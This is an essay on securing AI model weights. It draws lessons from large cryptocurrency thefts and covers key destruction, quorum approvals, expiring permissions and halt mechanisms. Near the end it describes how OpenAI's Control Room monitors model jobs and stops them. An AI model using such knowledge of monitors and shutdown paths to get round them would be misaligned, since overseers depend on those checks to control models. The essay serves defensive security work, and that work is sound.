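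The equivalent evidence about model weights is mostly in the AI company's own logs. A company that catches an intruder copying its weights may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or showing the thief how much it knows. Rivals running the same vulnerable software may then never hear about the break-in.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important way to improve AI security, behind only a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states. They ranked it sixth for cost-effectiveness. Under this proposal, AI companies, other industries and governments would exchange incident reports and warnings about attackers through trusted channels.

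Companies that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about them. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. Both sets of reports go to officials, so a rival with the same weakness may still have to wait for someone to pass the warning on.

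## What can be done after a theft?

Two companies froze about $1.8 billion of the money stolen from Binance within 40 minutes of the largest transfer. Tether, which issues the dollar-pegged token USDT, froze 971 million USDT after 37 minutes, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Nobody can freeze model weights once a thief has a readable copy, but if the thief has only an encrypted copy, the company that owns the weights may still be able to make it useless.

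### How people stop stolen coins

Stablecoins such as USDT and USDC are dollar-pegged tokens, each run by a program on a ledger. The company that issues a stablecoin can add any address to a blocklist, and the program then rejects transfers from that address, even those with a valid signature. The thief still has the key and the tokens but cannot move the tokens.

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody has a blocklist for them. Ripple, the company most closely associated with XRP, could freeze 40.5 million of its own dollar token, RLUSD, but not the stolen XRP. These coins become easier to stop when the thief sends them to an exchange, because the exchange then holds the key and can refuse to pay out. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs said further recovery depended on finding the funds at exchanges in time for authorities to secure them (EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion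 in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026).

The people who run a ledger can also intervene if enough of them agree. On 22 May 2025 a thief exploited a bug in Cetus, an exchange that runs as a program on the Sui ledger, and took about $225 million. Sui's validators refused to process transactions from the thief's addresses. After a vote, they adopted a software change that moved the money without the thief's signature. They froze and returned $162 million, according to *H1 2025 Crypto Losses Outpace 2024*, but the thief had already moved much of the rest to Ethereum, which Sui's validators do not control.

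Ethereum's own users did something similar in 2016, after an attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's program prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that moved the ether to a refund program, and most of the network adopted the change in July. A minority kept running the old software, so the ledger split in two, and the attacker's coins remained valid on the smaller one, Ethereum Classic. Far more businesses now depend on Ethereum's records, and leading developers dismissed calls in 2025 to reverse the Bybit theft.

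Smaller networks can still act quickly. Arbitrum, which runs on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council with emergency powers. Less than four hours after the main transfer from Binance 14, the council moved 8,426 ether and some other tokens, together worth about $30 million, out of the attacker's Arbitrum wallet.

### Frozen, recovered and returned

Frozen coins are still at the thief's address. They are recovered when someone else takes control of them, and returned only when the owner has them back. By late November, most of the money that was stopped after the Binance theft had only been frozen.

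Circle, for example, can block USDC at the thieves' addresses but has no technical way to move it. In November the US government asked a court for ownership of more than $1.1 billion of this USDC, held at 36 addresses on 18 ledgers. As NewsBTC's *Binance Hack: US Moves to Recover $1.1 Billion* (2026) explains, Circle would issue replacement tokens to the government if the court agreed. Even then, Binance would not automatically get them, because a judge has to decide who has a valid claim.

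Arbitrum's council controls the coins it moved, but they remain locked until the network's community votes on what to do with them. CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* (2026) quotes a Binance statement of 30 October that it had begun recovering assets. Three weeks later, Binance had not disclosed how much it had received, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack: US$ 2.85 billion frozen and recovery uncertain* (2026).

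Published totals for the frozen money range from $2.54 billion to about $3 billion:

| Who counted | As of | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | 29 October, 23:35 UTC | $2.54 billion |
| TRM Labs | 30 October, 00:30 UTC | $2.7 billion |
| Donnelly | 30 October | $2.84 billion |
| Binance | 30 October, 19:33 UTC | About $3 billion |
| Elliptic, a blockchain analysis firm | 20 November | $2.85 billion, including seized coins |
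| US Department of Justice | 23 November | Over $2.9 billion, including seized and returned coins |

The early totals rose as more companies acted. The later differences probably come from changing prices and from what each organisation counted. EconoTimes' *Binance Says Partners Froze About $3 Billion in Stolen Assets After Hack* (2026) notes that Binance's figure includes assets frozen by several partners. The total in the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) already includes the $1.1 billion the department wants the court to hand over, so adding that sum to the total would count it twice. These figures suggest that companies and authorities stopped 40% to 48% of the stolen money.

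Estimates of the amount that nobody can freeze differ more. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) says the attacker still held roughly $2.4 billion, while Donnelly puts the unfreezable amount at $3.33 billion. The smaller figure covers only ether and bitcoin, and the larger one presumably adds other coins without a blocklist, such as about $296 million in XRP and 970,500 SOL, the Solana ledger's currency.

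The thieves accepted losses to get rid of their stablecoins. They bought ether with about 325 million USDT at more than 10% above the market price, and used another 60 million USDT as collateral to borrow ether from a lending program. Novaknown reports that the analysis firm Bitquery estimated they lost $119 million on bad prices.

Binance has also gone to court over coins that nobody can freeze. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that a court in Abu Dhabi granted the company an order. The order can cover up to $6.5 billion, but that figure is a limit and not the value of coins already found. *Binance Seeks Global Freeze Order for 23,444 Addresses Holding 21,543 Bitcoin (BTC)* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 1 December Binance was also seeking a worldwide order over addresses holding 21,543 bitcoin. Such an order could stop an exchange from paying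 the thieves for the coins, although it cannot stop a bitcoin transfer.

### How often freezing works

Binance was unusually lucky that much of what the thieves took was in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. Almost everything stolen from Bybit was ether, and companies froze only about 3% of it in the days after the theft.

Bitget's thieves took assets that companies could have frozen, but they swapped most of them for other cryptocurrencies first. Tether and Circle froze only $318,000 of the $387.5 million stolen, or 0.08%, according to White's *Bitget crypto exchange hacked for $388 million, pauses withdrawals*. The size of the Binance theft may have made such swaps harder for its thieves. They already had to accept poor prices for 325 million USDT, and would have found it much harder to sell five times as much in half an hour.

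Victims of cryptocurrency theft usually recover little or nothing. The security firm Blockaid examined 60 attacks between January and August 2026, with total losses of $1.18 billion, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* (2026). By 2 September, victims had recovered $9.8 million, or 0.8%. Another $81.4 million was frozen but not returned. In 55 of the 60 cases, nobody froze or recovered anything.

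One reason was that thieves moved quickly. In the 59 cases where Blockaid could time the thief's first transfer, the median was 17 minutes after the theft, and in 13 of them it took less than a minute. Tether took 37 minutes to make its first large freeze for the biggest exchange in the world, with the whole industry watching. A smaller victim might not have noticed the theft by then. A thief can put a stablecoin out of the issuer's reach by swapping it for ether, but not by moving it to a new address, because the issuer can block that address too.

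Blockaid also found $287.1 million at known addresses, mostly in assets that nobody could freeze. The owners still can't recover this money, although anyone can see where it is.

In Blockaid's sample, ledger operators, validators and similar bodies accounted for $90.4 million of the $91.2 million frozen or recovered. Stablecoin issuers contributed very little, although they did nearly all the freezing after the Binance theft. A few large cases can greatly change the overall rate. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) estimates that about 7% of $4.04 billion was returned in 2025, or roughly $280 million. If that includes the $162 million from Cetus, one intervention accounts for more than half of the amount returned.

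Some thieves give money back voluntarily. In September 2026 someone took 3,998.5 bitcoin from the Liquid Network and left a message saying they were a "whitehat", a security researcher who exploits a weakness to get it fixed. After negotiation, they returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept the rest, worth about $48 million. A government that steals coins to fund itself is unlikely to make such a deal.

### Can anyone freeze stolen weights?

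Stolen weights cannot be frozen or clawed back once they are decrypted. A blocked USDC token is useless because everyone who might accept it relies on the same ledger, where the transfer would fail. A computer running a model does not check any record of who owns the weights, so the model works equally well for the thief, and no issuer or group of validators can stop it.

Getting the weights back would not help much either. When Liquid's attackers returned 3,400 bitcoin, they no longer had them. Someone who returns stolen weights may have kept a copy, and the company cannot prove otherwise. For the same reason, paying a ransom for a promise to delete the weights is pointless.

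Encrypted weights are different as long as the thief doesn't have the key. The company can then make the stolen copy permanently unreadable, although it has to destroy the right key. A thief who copied the company's storage probably took the data key along with the weights, still encrypted under the second key. Deleting the company's own copy of the data key would achieve nothing, because the thief could recover it from the stolen files after getting the second key. The company therefore has to destroy the second key, and could do so as follows:

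1. Stop releasing the second key, except to one trusted machine that will re-encrypt the weights.
2. Encrypt the weights with a new data key, and encrypt that with a new second key. Do the same for any other files that depend on the old second key.
3. Check that the new copies open.
4. Destroy the old second key and every unencrypted copy of the old data key, including those in backups and in the memory of machines that have run the model.

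If the second key is split 3-of-5, destroying three shares is enough, because the remaining two reveal nothing about the key. If the thief has already copied one share, the three destroyed shares must come from the other four. That leaves one share plus the thief's copy, one fewer than the three needed.

This procedure is an inference from how encryption keys work, and there seems to be no public example of an AI company using it after a theft. Its one large advantage over freezing coins is that the company is not racing a thief who needs 17 minutes. The company could destroy the key a year after the theft and still make the stolen file useless, provided the thief had not got the key by then, which may be hard for the company to confirm.

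Withholding the key has the same effect as destroying it, except that the company can reverse it, so it is a sensible first step when staff suspect a theft but have not confirmed one. If the company destroyed a key by mistake and the new copies turned out to be damaged, it could lose its own model.

### Courts, chips and hardware

Once a thief can read the weights, the remaining remedies only make the weights harder to use or sell. A court can punish a thief it can reach, as the conviction of Linwei Ding shows, and the prospect of prison may deter other employees. Prison is much less of a threat to foreign intelligence officers. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none had stood trial ten years later.

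Takedown orders work against websites and companies that obey them. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices, and the code-sharing site GitHub removed a program for downloading the weights, but people kept sharing the weights directly between their own computers. When Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, appeared the following year, Mistral's chief executive didn't demand its removal, but jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit the company. An order could still keep a stolen model out of mainstream cloud services and make it risky for a legitimate business to use, but it wouldn't affect a thief who never publishes the model.

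Governments can also try to deny the thief computing power. The imagined two-terabyte model would need the memory of at least 25 Nvidia H100s, which have 80 GB each. Compressed to a quarter of their size, the weights would fit on a single server with eight H100s, though the model would probably lose some quality. A shortage of chips would therefore limit how many people could use the stolen model at once, but would not stop a small team of hackers from using it. The states most capable of stealing a model already have plenty of computing power.

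Cloud companies could refuse suspicious customers, but they would struggle to tell which model a customer is running. Confidential computing makes this harder, because the hardware that protects an AI company's weights could also hide a thief's copy from the cloud company.

A company can also bind weights to particular hardware before any theft, as *Tessera* does, so that a copy of the file will not run elsewhere. This is another way of withholding the key, and it has the same limit. A thief who reads the weights after the chip has decrypted them can run them on other hardware.

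### Does a stolen model lose its value?

Unlike stolen bitcoin, which can change in price but which newer bitcoin does not make obsolete, a stolen model gradually loses its advantage as other models catch up. These include open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

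If those gaps stay the same, a closed model stolen on its release date would outperform the free alternatives for about three months, or for six to seven months at hacking tasks. This makes slow theft less attractive. At the 130 kB/s cap in the earlier example, copying two terabytes takes about six months. By then a free model might be just as good for most purposes, so a commercial rival might decide that the theft was not worth the trouble.

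These estimates probably understate how long the most valuable models keep their lead. They compare open models with those the public can use, but a thief inside an AI company may find a stronger model that the company hasn't released. The thief could also use the stolen model to speed up its own AI research, and would keep any progress after the model became outdated.

The more serious objection is that a stolen model's dangerous abilities do not fade with time. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen can do so just as well five years later. Better models may reduce the thief's advantage over everyone else, but they do not reduce the harm the stolen model can do. If the advantage disappears because everyone can download an equally dangerous model, the public is in more danger.

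Whether the harm from a stolen model shrinks depends more on defences than on newer models. The model's hacking ability may become less useful as software companies fix the flaws it can find. Defences against a new pathogen, such as vaccines and better ventilation, take much longer to put in place. Rapid AI progress therefore somewhat limits the competitive damage from a theft, but does very little to reduce the risk of biological weapons. An open model can also match a stolen one on general tests without having the same dangerous abilities, so average scores may not show when the theft stops mattering.

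### Paying for the loss

Cryptocurrency customers can recover their money even if nobody catches the thief. According to Radar Digital, Binance said it had replaced all the affected assets by 13 November, using its own money, an emergency fund and an insurance fund. Bitget also said it could cover its loss. One bitcoin is as good as another, so a customer who receives a replacement has lost little except time. However, some traders lost money because they could not reach their accounts while withdrawals and deposits were suspended.

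Compensation does much less after a theft of weights than after a theft of cryptocurrency. The AI company still has its model, and damages could make up for some lost business. But no payment takes away the thief's ability to use the model, and paying the victims of an attack made with it would be a poor substitute for preventing the attack.

The chance of recovering stolen funds affects how much it is worth spending on prevention. Suppose a custodian has a 10% chance each year of losing $1 billion, for an expected annual loss of $100 million. If it could recover 42% of a theft, roughly the share frozen at Binance by TRM Labs' count, the expected loss would fall to $58 million. Halving the chance of a theft instead would reduce it to $50 million, and doing both would reduce it to $29 million. The custodian has good reason to pay for both, although 42% is optimistic, given that the victims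 in Blockaid's count had recovered only 0.8%.

Stolen weights that have been decrypted can almost never be recovered, so an AI company has to reduce the harm almost entirely by making theft less likely or by interrupting it. A response team can still be very valuable while the copying is under way. If a theft would take six months and staff cut the connection after one, the thief has about a sixth of the file, which is probably of little use without a lot of further training. On-call staff need permission to cut that connection, even if it means taking a profitable service offline, and practice in withholding and replacing the keys.

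After a complete theft, the company has one advantage over a robbed exchange, because it still has its own copy of the model. It can test the model to learn what the thief can now do, use it to look for software flaws the thief is likely to find, and warn the people who can fix them.

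## Which lessons about approvals carry over to model weights?

An AI company can rarely undo a theft of its weights, so it matters a lot who must approve access to them. Companies broadly accept the need to control access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists weight security among the elements they share.

Some AI companies also require more than one person's approval. Anthropic listed two-party authorization among the security measures it introduced in May 2025 to protect weights from non-state attackers. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework includes multi-party approval for sensitive actions, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Google DeepMind has said it aims to limit how many people can access weights on their own.

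Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, each company decides which actions need two people's approval, with the emphasis on work with the most sensitive models and the keys that protect them. For any operation on those models' weights, at least one of the two people must have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. The company can enforce two-person approval with split knowledge, where each person holds only part of a secret, or with approval software. Thiergart and colleagues consider the second person particularly important because private background checks are a limited defence against a state's agents.

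Three people approved the transaction in the Bybit theft, so a rule requiring two approvals would not have prevented it. The cryptocurrency thefts suggest what else such a rule needs, although applying their lessons to model weights is mostly inference.

### Approvers must see what will happen

Bybit's signers all relied on one falsified web page. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends that signers run a checking program on a separate, secure computer. The program computes the transaction's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the data changes. The signer compares this hash, byte by byte, with the one shown on the hardware device. If the web page displayed one transaction and sent another to the device, the hashes differ.

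Trail of Bits had no inside knowledge of Bybit and extrapolated some details of its practices. But it describes a similar pattern in thefts of $230 million from the exchange WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital, so the problem was not limited to Bybit.

Someone who approves a release of weights needs the same kind of independent view, on a device that the person requesting the release does not control:

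| | Transfer of coins | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is released | The amount and the currency | The exact version of the model |
| Where it goes | The receiving address | The machines that will get the key, identified by their own attestations |
| What code is involved | Any change to the wallet's program | The hash of the program that will handle the weights |
| How long it lasts | Usually one transaction | The time at which the machines must erase the weights |

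Code that handles model weights is much harder to judge than an ordinary payment. A signer can judge the payment almost entirely by its amount and address, but neither a matching hash nor an attestation shows that a program is safe.

Somebody therefore has to review the source code and show that it produces the program with that hash. Distrust's rules for cryptocurrency custody require the programmer to sign the code and a separate expert to sign it after a security review. At least two parties without a common manager, such as the IT department and the infrastructure team, then build the program and sign the result. An approver at an AI company could check that both teams had produced the hash on the screen, but would still have to rely on the reviewers to have understood the code.

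The SL5 draft covers part of this. AI chips have to pass attestation before anyone sends them sensitive data, and they must not run unsigned code. Its dual authorization rule doesn't specify what the two approvers see. A company could follow the rule and still have both people click "approve" on the same web page, as happened at Bybit.

### Holders must not share a weakness

Ronin's attacker needed signatures from five of nine validators and got all five through one company. Multichain's key shares were on separate servers, but all the servers were under one man's cloud account. A rule requiring three of five people to approve use of the key to a model's weights could fail in the same way, and a small calculation shows how much shared control matters.

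Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each holder, independently of the others. The chance of getting at least three is:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81%
- Exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.045%
- All five: 0.1⁵ = 0.001%

The total is about 0.86%. If there is also a 5% chance that something the holders share, such as a flaw in the approval software, gives the attacker all five at once, the quorum's chance of failing rises to about 5.8%. That is 5% from the shared weakness, plus 0.86% of the remaining 95% from separate compromises.

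| Approvals needed | Chance of failure without a shared weakness | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 5.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Requiring all five approvals barely reduces the risk, and it lets one absent holder block everything. Keeping the threshold at three but halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce the total risk to 3.3%. The percentages are invented, but the shared weakness will account for most of the risk whenever it is much more likely than three separate break-ins.

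A 3-of-5 quorum needs approval devices from at least three manufacturers to withstand a flaw in any one product. With only two, one manufacturer must have supplied at least three of the five holders, and a flaw in its product gives an attacker a quorum. With three manufacturers, the company can divide the devices two, two and one. A flaw in one product then compromises at most two holders, and the attacker still has to compromise one of the other three. If each has a 10% chance of being compromised, the attacker has a 27% chance of success. The same reasoning applies to anything else the holders share, including their phones, their cloud provider and the people who repair their laptops.

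Distrust goes further for custodians that face state attackers. They should write two separate versions of the signing software and of the software that enforces their rules, run the two versions on hardware from unrelated supply chains, and release a result only if both versions produce identical results.

The SL5 draft has a narrower version, taken from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". It requires every network link between two protected sites to pass through at least two encryption devices in sequence, from different suppliers. If each device had a 5% chance of containing a flaw the attacker could use, the chance that both did would be 0.25% if the flaws were unrelated, but 5% if the devices were identical.

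Thiergart and colleagues apply the Rule of Two only to these encryption devices, though they also want varied suppliers for other critical parts where feasible. Extending the rule to the approval system looks worthwhile, because the system only has to decide whether a request meets the rules, and two small programs can easily compare a yes or a no. However, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose catalogue of security controls the draft builds on, warns that more varied technology adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

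Variety in the chips that run the model could even make the weights less safe. An attacker has to defeat both encryption devices on a link, but only one of two kinds of chip, because each kind holds a full set of decrypted weights. If each kind of chip has a 5% chance of having a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

People are harder to separate than devices. Distrust recommends key holders from different teams who live in different places. To defend against well-funded groups, it recommends signing sites that are hours of travel apart and share no staff. The SL5 draft instead requires two authorised people to be present together in its protected areas, so that each can watch the other. This makes sense for physical work on a server, but one armed intruder could threaten both people. The people who approve a key release do not need to be in the same room, so an AI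 company could follow Distrust's advice for those approvals.

The company's holders would still have the same employer. A chief executive who wanted the weights released could pressure all of them, and so could a government with power over the company. An outside holder would reduce this risk but gain some power to obstruct the company.

NIST suggests rotating the people who share dual authorization, to make collusion harder. Suppose a spy service has recruited two of a company's 20 approvers. If the system picks two approvers at random for each request, the chance of picking both spies is 1 in 190. If the requester can pick the approvers, rotation offers no protection. The system should also record refusals and withdrawn requests, or a spy could keep submitting the same request until the system picked both spies.

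### Changes to the approval system need approval too

Bybit's attackers replaced the program that enforced the quorum. Binance's attackers used one engineer's stored credential to install software that could reach the signing service. Both groups found it easier to alter or get around the approval system than to win over or impersonate enough approvers.

An AI company has many equivalents, including the list of programs that may receive the key, the list of approvers, the number of approvals required and the software that counts them. Suppose releasing the key requires approval from three of five holders, but any one of ten administrators can edit the counting software. If an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each administrator, the chance of compromising at least one is 65%, so the 0.86% calculated for the holders no longer matters much.

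A change to the rules should therefore need at least as many independent approvals as the most dangerous action it could permit. Trail of Bits also suggests removing the dangerous option where possible. Bybit could have disabled the wallet feature that let an ordinary-looking order replace the wallet's program, or made each signature valid for only one version of that program. An AI company could similarly tie each approval to the hash of one program, so that the approval could not release the key to a later version.

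Anthropic lists both two-party authorization and change management, which means formal control over changes to its systems. The SL5 draft has stricter rules for the weight enclave, where machines can read the weights. Only software the company has specifically allowed can run there, and all code has to be tested and cryptographically signed first. Programmers cannot type and run new code inside the enclave.

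These rules are more burdensome for an AI company than for a cryptocurrency custodian. A cold wallet's program can stay the same for years, but researchers constantly change the code that trains and studies models. Thiergart and colleagues handle this by letting less thoroughly reviewed experiments run elsewhere in the protected network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. Research that has to read the weights, such as studying how a model works internally, still needs the more thorough review.

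A company that discovers a flaw in its approval software may want it repaired within an hour, but an urgent request for a repair may also come from an attacker. One sensible arrangement would let a single person tighten the rules immediately, for instance by removing a program from the approved list, but require a quorum and a waiting period for any change that loosens them. Trail of Bits similarly recommends delaying movements of funds to give staff time to respond to an attack.

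### Permissions must expire

The Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf, which Sky Mavis needed for about a month. Nobody revoked the permission, and the Ronin attacker used it the following spring. An AI company accumulates similar unneeded permissions when nobody removes access after an engineer changes teams, a contractor finishes a project or a machine finishes testing a model.

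Some large technology companies already avoid permanent access to critical systems. Instead, engineers must explain to a colleague why they need access, and they get it for a limited time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges (permissions that people or programs hold all the time) when it rebuilt its research environment over the summer.

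If an engineer needs access to the weights for four hours a week, temporary permission removes that access for the other 164 hours. Someone who steals the engineer's password at a random moment has only about a 2% chance of finding the access switched on. But an intruder who controls the engineer's computer can wait for the next approved session. Binance's attackers were patient enough to spend weeks recruiting the second engineer.

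Expiring approvals can interrupt a slow theft if the company also has an egress limit, though they cannot recover weights that an intruder has already copied. With a limit of 10 MB/s, an intruder could take 288 gigabytes in an eight-hour session, or about 14% of a two-terabyte model, so a full copy would need seven sessions. With a limit of 1 MB/s, it would need 70, and each would require a new approval and give someone another chance to ask questions.

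Machines that serve customers need access for much longer. If people had to renew thousands of these permissions every day, they would soon stop reading them. Software can renew a permission when the machine, program and model are unchanged, and send the request to people when any of them has changed. Each permission still needs a final expiry date after which people must review it, or the automatic renewals would recreate the permanent access they replaced.

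### A halt must reach the machines

Binance suspended withdrawals, but the attackers' program kept moving coins because it did not depend on Binance's withdrawal system. An AI company could make the same mistake if it closed its public chatbot but left the machines behind it running.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, introduces a system of that name which can stop research jobs across the company. It covers the use of models in training, testing and data processing, and it halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

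1. A monitoring system finds a problem with a job and sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
2. The next time the job asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. The software finds that the job has lost its permission and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions that takes time to update. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it, so an attacker cannot keep a job running by disabling the system that would stop it.

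This is a much deeper halt than Binance's because it acts where the model produces its output. But it would not necessarily stop someone from stealing the weights, because it works by refusing requests to use a model, and an intruder can copy weights from a machine's memory without making a request. To stop a theft, the company would also have to cut the network connection, stop releasing keys and erase the weights from the affected machines. The 35-second figure does not cover OpenAI's public services, which 凤凰网 reports run on a more centralised system with its own shutdown procedures.

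Stopping the machines is only the last part of the delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring first detected worrying activity by a model. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. A job might therefore run for an hour before the 35-second shutdown began, although 凤凰网 reports that the monitoring can now pause some jobs without waiting for staff.

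If the same times applied to a theft, the amount copied would depend almost entirely on the egress limit. In an hour and 35 seconds, an intruder could copy about 36 gigabytes at 10 MB/s, which is less than 2% of the two-terabyte model. At one gigabyte a second, the intruder could copy the whole model in about 33 minutes.

An AI company has one clear advantage over a cryptocurrency custodian: it, or a cloud provider working for it, controls the machines that hold the weights and can disconnect them before a full copy leaves. Binance could not switch off the Ethereum ledger and had to produce a new signature to cancel the attackers' control of its wallet.

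Any one of several people should be able to order a stop, because waiting for a second approval gives a thief more time. NIST similarly tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorization where public safety needs an immediate response. Restarting should require a quorum, because an attacker might try to talk one tired employee into it.

Easy halts also have drawbacks. An attacker who wants to damage the company can trigger a halt deliberately, and a system that stops everything when it fails can turn a small fault into a lost day of research. Thiergart and colleagues list a related question as unresolved: how to provide backups for encryption devices that cut the connection when they break.

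A bill before the US Congress in August 2026 would have required AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. A company that could close only its customer-facing service could hardly claim to have that ability.

### Replacing keys after a suspected theft

When a custodian suspects that someone has copied a signing key, it can create a new key and transfer the coins to the new key's address. If it does this before the thief takes the coins, they are as safe as they were before the key was copied, and the thief's copy controls only an empty address. LuBian did this with its remaining coins within days of its loss.

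Re-encrypting weights does not protect a copy that a thief can already read. An AI company should still replace a suspect key, but it also has to find out whether anyone used the old key and what they could read with it.

Key replacement works better before a thief has a full quorum. The holders of a split key can refresh their shares, which changes every share but keeps the secret the same. In the earlier example, the secret was 7, the line was 7 + 3z, and holders 1, 2 and 3 had the shares 10, 2 and 5. To refresh them, the holders add a random line that passes through zero, such as 4z. The new line is 7 + 7z, and the shares modulo 11 become 3, 10 and 6.

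Suppose a thief copied holder 1's share before the change and holder 2's share after it. Both shares are 10. Combining them with the usual coefficients gives 2 × 10 + 10 × 10 = 120, which is 10 modulo 11, so the thief doesn't get the secret, 7. Holders 1 and 2 can still recover it from their new shares, 3 and 10, because 2 × 3 + 10 × 10 = 106, which is 7 modulo 11. In a real system, the holders generate the random line together so that nobody knows all the changes.

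Periodically refreshing key shares carries over fully to the key that protects encrypted weights. The holders must erase their old shares, including any in backups, or a thief could collect an old set. With monthly refreshes, a thief would have to compromise three of five holders within the same month, instead of one at a time over several years.

### Rewards and proofs of reserves

A victim of cryptocurrency theft may let the thief keep part of the money in exchange for returning the rest, as happened after the Liquid Network theft. That bargain makes no sense for weights, because the thief could keep a copy. An AI company could still reward a researcher who reports a flaw before anyone uses it, or an insider who reveals who has a stolen copy, since neither reward depends on a thief's promise to delete a file.

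Proofs of reserves do not carry over to model weights either. After the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 without enough assets to repay its customers, other exchanges began publishing evidence that they held the coins they owed. In a typical proof, the exchange shows which addresses it controls, for example by signing a message with the addresses' keys. It also publishes a commitment to its customers' balances, which lets each customer check that the total includes theirs. If the addresses held at least that total, the exchange had enough coins at that moment, provided it had not borrowed them for the proof or left out other debts.

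An AI company could easily prove that it has its weights by publishing their hash and letting an auditor compute the hash of the stored file. But the hashes would still match if someone had copied the file.

Even for coins, the proof shows only that nobody has taken them yet. Someone copied Mt. Gox's keys before emptying its wallet, and the exchange could have signed a valid proof in between.

The nearest useful equivalent for weights would be a proof of how the company used the decryption key. The SL5 draft calls for tamper-evident logs of the checks on programs and machines. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who alters an old entry has to alter all the later ones too. If the key service kept a log like this of every key release, an outside auditor could compare it with the signed approvals. With 412 releases but only 411 approvals, the extra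 release would need an explanation. Even if the records matched, an intruder might have copied the weights from the memory of an approved machine.

### Delay and routine approval

One objection to all these approvals is that they slow people down and soon become a formality. If a company has 100 requests a day and two people each spend ten minutes checking every request, the checks take more than 33 hours of work a day. The approvers will probably start to skim, especially if the last thousand requests were harmless.

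Adding a second approver can even reduce security. Suppose one careful person catches 70% of malicious requests. With two approvers, each may relax because the other is also checking. If each now catches only 30%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 49% of malicious requests, compared with the 30% that one careful person would miss. These figures are invented too, but Bybit's three signers show that several experienced people can approve the same malicious transaction.

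The best response is to ask people to approve far fewer requests. If 98 of the 100 requests would start an approved program on a known machine for the usual length of time, software can grant them under fixed rules. The other two would take 40 minutes of people's time in total, so people could check them properly. Distrust recommends similar automatic limits on the size and frequency of transactions a signing machine will accept.

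Binance's signing service shows the danger in this reply, since it signed the attackers' orders without human approval. The automatic rules therefore have to be narrow, and people have to approve any change to them. A company can also test its approvers by occasionally sending them false requests, such as ones with the wrong program hash, and counting how many they refuse. If they approve most of them, the quorum provides little protection.

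Some delay will remain, and researchers will notice it. A company's willingness to tolerate it probably depends on how seriously the company takes the threat. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. It accepted these burdens only after a serious security incident and early evidence that its next model might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. Having two people check a handful of unusual requests each day would be a much smaller burden.

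## Where in an AI company can a quorum be used?

Cryptocurrency exchanges keep most of their coins in cold storage, where several people can approve every transfer, and the rest in hot wallets. EconoTimes' *92.80% of Identified Exchange Bitcoin (BTC) Reserves Are Held in Cold Wallets* put the share in cold storage at 92.8% for bitcoin and 94.2% for ether in late November 2026, up from about 36% for each at the start of 2020. An AI company can protect models in storage the same way, but not models in use.

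An exchange with 7% of its bitcoin in hot wallets can pay ordinary withdrawals from that 7%, and a thief who empties those wallets does not get the other 93%. A machine with 7% of a model's weights, however, cannot answer any questions. Each working copy contains the whole model, so a single break-in can expose all of it. Exchanges also keep most of their money in the wallets they use least, whereas an AI company's most valuable model is usually the one its customers or researchers use most.

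Cold storage suits a company's whole collection of models better than it suits a model in use. If the company has 200 saved checkpoints and runs five of them, the other 195 can stay encrypted until somebody needs one. Each model moves between hot and cold storage over time, and a quorum is much more useful at some points than at others.

### From training to retirement

A quorum can approve the start of a training run but little after that. If the machines adjust the weights every ten seconds, they produce 8,640 versions a day, too many for people to approve individually. Before the run starts, the quorum's members can check the training program, the list of machines and the planned length of the run.

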